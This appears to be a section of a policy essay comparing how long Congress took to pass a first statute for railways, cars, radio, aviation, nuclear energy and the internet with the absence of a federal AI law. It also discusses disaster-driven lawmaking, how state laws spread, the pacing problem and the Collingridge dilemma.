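The next table shows the number of years from three starting points to the first broad statute. For radio, the end point is the 1927 act, because the 1912 act came before broadcasting. The mass-use dates are rough judgements. A negative number means the law came before the starting point.

| Technology and statute | Years from invention | Years from first commercial use | Years from mass use |
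|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1887 | 83 (1804) | 57 (1830) | 37 (1850) |
| Cars, 1966 | 80 (1886) | 70 (1896) | 41 (1925) |
| Radio, 1927 | 32 (1895) | 28 (1899) | −3 (1930) |
| Internet, 1996 | 27 (1969) | 7 (1989) | −4 (2000) |
| Aviation, 1926 | 23 (1903) | 12 (1914) | −24 (1950) |
| Nuclear energy, 1946 | 8 (1938) | −11 (1957) | −29 (1975) |
| AI, none by December 2026 | 70 so far (1956) | 46 so far (1980) | 4 so far (2022) |
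| Generative AI, none by December 2026 | 9 so far (2017) | 6 so far (2020) | 4 so far (2022) |

The lag between AI and statutes on it ranges from four to 70 years, depending on the starting point. The longest count starts with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, and the shortest with the release of ChatGPT. Another possible start is around 1980, when companies began selling AI programs called expert systems. For generative AI, the count could start with the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or with OpenAI's first sales of access to such a model.

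Only cars and railways took longer than AI to get a statute if AI is dated from 1956, and only nuclear energy took less time if AI is dated from 2017. The later date is better for bills about chatbots and frontier models, since nobody in 1956 could have written a useful law on either. But it is too late for the many AI bills that deal with older software, such as programs that score job applicants.

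Congress's record on AI looks worst in the mass-use column. In four of the six earlier cases, a broad federal law was in place before most people used the technology, but no such law was in place for AI. This comparison depends on 2022 being the right year for mass use of AI, and the AI figures will keep growing until Congress passes such a law.

The lag also depends on which statute marks its end. Using the Radio Act of 1912 would cut radio's lag by 15 years. A first statute may also have little effect. National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the railway act as not very effective in practice, and federal regulators did not gain the power to set maximum rates until 1906, 76 years after the first passenger line. At the state level, Colorado's 2024 AI act came 18 months after ChatGPT and never took effect.

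### Do disasters produce statutes?

Peter Collier, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, recommended a national food and drug law in 1880. Congress defeated the bill. Members introduced more than 100 food and drug bills over the next 25 years, according to the Food and Drug Administration's chronology, *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*.

If the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was the only bill to succeed, the enactment rate was under 1%. Counting two narrower laws, on imported tea and on vaccines, would raise it to no more than 3%. The rate for AI bills in Congress was similarly low in 2024, at 1.8%.

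The 1906 act banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs but didn't require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1933 the FDA proposed replacing the act, but Congress still had not passed the new bill four years later, when a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The medicine killed 107 people, many of them children. Congress passed the bill in 1938, requiring drug makers to show that new drugs were safe. In The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, a researcher who studied the case says it took "a disaster like this" to get senators to vote for the bill.

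Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on stronger drug rules in 1960, but his bill "was going nowhere", according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Marks 100 Years of Drug Manufacturing Oversight*. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the US market. Congress passed stronger drug rules in 1962, in response to harm that had happened mostly abroad.

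In both cases the disaster revived an existing bill. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that legislators often want evidence of harm before they act. A disaster supplies that evidence, but drafting and negotiating a law from scratch would take much longer than the months between the poisonings and the 1938 act. This is one reason to introduce bills that have little immediate chance of passing. Congress could return to the text of the FRONTIER Act or its rivals after a serious AI accident, even if the bills expire in January 2027.

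The first table lists 11 years in which Congress passed a broad statute. Only three of them (1912, 1938 and 1962) came shortly after a deadly accident or a drug disaster, or four if the atomic bombings count. In 1906 and 1966, much of the pressure for legislation came from journalists and campaigners who publicised harms that had been going on for years.

Congress passed the Radio Act four months after the Titanic sank, but the sinking was not the only reason for it, since governments had already scheduled an international conference on maritime radio for that summer. Some disasters produce no broad statute. In 1955, a polio vaccine that was supposed to contain only inactivated virus was linked to about 260 cases of polio. In response, the government made its vaccine regulators a separate division.

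Aviation manufacturers and airlines wanted federal licensing, so it didn't take a disaster to get a law passed. They wanted it partly because passengers and insurers didn't trust a business known for stunt flying. Some AI companies also want a federal law, but mainly one that would displace state laws, and Congress can't agree on whether to do that.

### When states act first

State legislatures regulated railway rates about 17 years before Congress did, flying 15 years before, and cars 65 years before. Nuclear energy is the clearest exception, because the federal government developed it in secret.

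Railway regulation is the closest parallel to the current argument over AI and preemption. Farmers' groups known as Grangers won state laws on railway rates in the 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877. In October 1886, in the Wabash case, the Court struck down an Illinois law because only Congress could regulate commerce between states. Congress had been debating a federal law for over a decade, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. It passed one a little over three months after the ruling.

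A court ruling against state AI laws might push Congress to act in the same way, but this is not a safe prediction, because by 1886 farmers, merchants and some railway managers all wanted a federal law, and both parties supported it. Without that agreement, the railway ruling would have left the railways unregulated.

### How fast do laws spread from state to state?

In 2002, California passed the first law requiring organisations to tell people about a breach of their personal data, and it took effect in 2003, according to Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*. No other state followed for more than two years. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint notified thousands of Californians that criminals had obtained their records. People in other states realised they had no right to the same notice, and about 20 more states passed breach laws that year.

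About 43 states had a data breach notification law by the end of 2008, but the rest took about another decade. Alabama became the fiftieth state to enact one on 28 March 2018, a week after South Dakota, according to Quarles' *One Is the Loneliest Number*.

The law firm counts a little over sixteen years between the first state's breach law and the last. The gap is fifteen and a half years if measured from the California governor's signature in September 2002, and less than fifteen if measured from the date the law took effect. The halfway point is more informative than any of these totals, because half the states had a breach law within about four years and a few late states account for most of the remaining time.

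The other three kinds of law are newer, so this table compares every kind at the same age. The deepfake counts are approximate because trackers disagree about whether a law written for real images also covers AI-generated ones.

| Kind of state law | First enacted | States after three years | States after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-breach notification | 2002 | About 23 | About 43 |
| Comprehensive privacy | 2018 | 3 | 19 |
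| Deepfakes in elections | 2019 | 2 | About 28 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2019 | Under 10 | Probably over 40 |

Privacy laws have spread much more slowly than breach laws. California passed the first comprehensive one in 2018, and Virginia and Colorado followed in 2021. Two more states joined in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024. None did in 2025. (The total of 19 leaves out Florida, whose law applies mainly to very large companies.)

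A breach law requires a company to send a notice after a data breach, while a comprehensive privacy law governs what the company does with data every day. Companies therefore have more reason to fight a privacy law, and legislators have more to disagree about. Washington's legislature considered a privacy bill for several years in a row and failed to pass it, largely because members couldn't agree on whether individuals should be able to sue.

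Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, but almost no other states did until image and voice generators became widely available and the 2024 presidential election approached. Laws on sexual deepfakes spread further, probably because most states could add a few words to an existing statute on intimate images or child abuse material. Election deepfake laws also restrict political speech, which the US constitution protects strongly. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's.

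Chatbot laws have had the fastest start. Five states enacted one in 2025 and 12 did in 2026. Some states acted in both years, so between 12 and 15 had a chatbot law within two years of the first. Two years after California enacted the first breach law, no other state had one. The comparison slightly favours chatbots because the count starts in a year when several states acted.

AI laws are spreading between states at different rates depending on what they regulate. Laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes are spreading as fast as data breach laws did, or faster. Frontier AI laws reached three states in about a year, and no state has copied Colorado's original rules on high-risk AI. Forecasts for an AI bill should therefore consider whether it is more like a breach law or a privacy law.

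Breach laws also show that people can be protected even if Congress never acts. Congress has never passed a general breach law, but the state laws amount to "a nationwide rule", in Dempsey's words, because companies with customers in every state have to comply with all of them.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification in the United States and Territories* (2022) stresses that protections under breach notification laws still differ between states. While Alabama and South Dakota were passing their first breach laws in 2018, other states were already widening theirs, according to Inside Privacy's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Eight of the states that acted by 2008 later extended their laws to biometric data such as fingerprints, but none of the seven states that acted later had done so when researchers compared them.

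The ChoicePoint breach became a national scandal because California's law, the first of its kind, forced the company to disclose it. That disclosure gave other states the evidence that persuaded them to legislate. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require incident reports, which could have the same effect if they become public.

### Does the law always fall behind?

Legal scholars call the gap between technical and legal change the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, who helped to popularise the term, argues that many laws are written as if technology will stand still, and that the institutions that could update them have become slower. Legislatures can take up only a few issues each session, agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend a new rule, and courts follow precedent.

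An often-cited example is the Delaney clause of 1958, which banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in animals. Legislators thought such substances were rare, but scientists later found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods contained traces of potential carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts enforced the clause as written. Congress didn't relax the rule for pesticide residues until 1996.

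The clause was too rigid, and passing it sooner would not have helped. The Radio Act of 1912 had a similar weakness. It licensed stations when radio mostly carried messages to and from ships, and it gave officials too little power to manage the broadcasters who began around 1920. A short lag can therefore be a bad sign if legislators wrote the law before they knew how the technology would be used.

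One remedy is to schedule reviews in advance. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles starting with the 1998 model year. Regulators reviewed the order every two years and repeatedly delayed and revised it. This kept the rule realistic, but it also left companies unsure what they would have to do and gave them a reason to argue for another delay. Colorado's AI act was also delayed and revised, in a less orderly way.

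Much of the evidence for the pacing problem is weaker than these examples. Writers often cite the growth of computing power, patents or scientific papers, then quote experts who say the law can't keep up. But that growth doesn't show how often new technologies cause harm that existing law fails to cover, which would be more useful to know. A law against fraud, for example, doesn't need to change every time chips get faster.

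### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Even a legislature that could act instantly would have to choose when to act. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the problem of lead in petrol. Later generations could see both, but by then they had built cities, jobs and an oil industry around the car.

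Both halves of the dilemma appear in arguments over AI bills. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 partly because he wanted to see how new regulations worked before adding a law. Supporters of early regulation warn that companies will be harder to regulate once everyone depends on their products.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society doesn't rely on any one technology, and making systems less sensitive to error. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice.

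Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without predicting how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance of their effects and knowledge that comes too late. For instance, the electric car was new in 1990, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

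I think "how much can anyone predict?" is the right question to ask about each AI bill, and the answers differ.

Fake nude images cause a familiar kind of harm, so legislators could write a sensible law about them as soon as the tools to make them existed. The effects of highly capable AI agents are much harder to foresee, which strengthens the case for rules that are easy to revise.

### Can existing law fill the gap?

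Critics of the "pacing problem", the idea that law lags behind technology, argue that courts, agencies and older laws provide much of the regulation before a new statute passes. In their view, counting the years until that statute overstates how long a technology went unregulated.

In 1916, half a century before Congress passed the federal car safety act, New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver whose wooden wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer rather than from Buick. Injured drivers elsewhere gradually gained similar rights. An agency can also move faster than Congress if it already has the authority. After someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, the FDA issued rules on tamper-resistant packaging that year, and Congress made tampering a federal crime in 1983.

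*Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a broader version of this argument about environmental and safety risks. It points out that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new kind of factory, for example, may emit a known pollutant, which regulators can already measure and limit. Advocates of control often fail in their first attempt or two, but regulation tends to catch up as the harm grows and solutions get cheaper. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as a leading example of his dilemma, has caused far fewer deaths in the US than coal.

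According to the same article, this doesn't work well when the way a technology causes harm is new, when the harm depends heavily on how people use it, or when one name covers many different things. It puts artificial intelligence in the last group. A law aimed at "AI" as a whole can easily cover harmless software and miss dangerous systems, and governors raised a similar objection when they vetoed bills as too broad.

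Old laws can also fail badly. Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, so the company that sold Elixir Sulfanilamide had broken the law only by calling it an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol. Courts can also widen such gaps. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 act didn't prohibit false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress responded in 1912, but its amendment required proof that the seller intended to defraud buyers, and that requirement lasted until 1938.

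Existing law works best when a victim can see the harm and identify who caused it, so the critics are more persuasive about fake images than about hiring software or frontier models.

### The technologies missing from the table

The table covers seven technologies, chosen because each eventually got a federal statute of some kind. Leaving out technologies that never got one makes Congress look faster and more reliable than it is.

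Suppose five technologies appeared 60 years ago. Congress regulated one after 10 years and another after 20, and has not regulated the other three. A study of only the two regulated technologies would report an average lag of 15 years, but the median lag for all five is at least 60 years.

In the 2000s, experts warned that regulation was falling far behind nanotechnology, in much the same terms that people now use about AI. Congress passed a law in 2003 to fund and coordinate research, but no broad statute on the risks followed. Agencies instead used their existing powers over chemicals, drugs and workplaces. A table of lags can't show whether that was a failure or a sensible decision, because the answer depends on how much harm it allowed.

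The evidence on disasters has the same flaw. Anyone who starts from famous statutes and looks backwards will find a disaster before many of them. A fair test would start with a list of disasters and count how many led to a statute within, say, five years. That list would include the polio vaccine cases of 1955 and OpenAI's security incident of July 2026. The OpenAI incident had not led to a federal law by December 2026.
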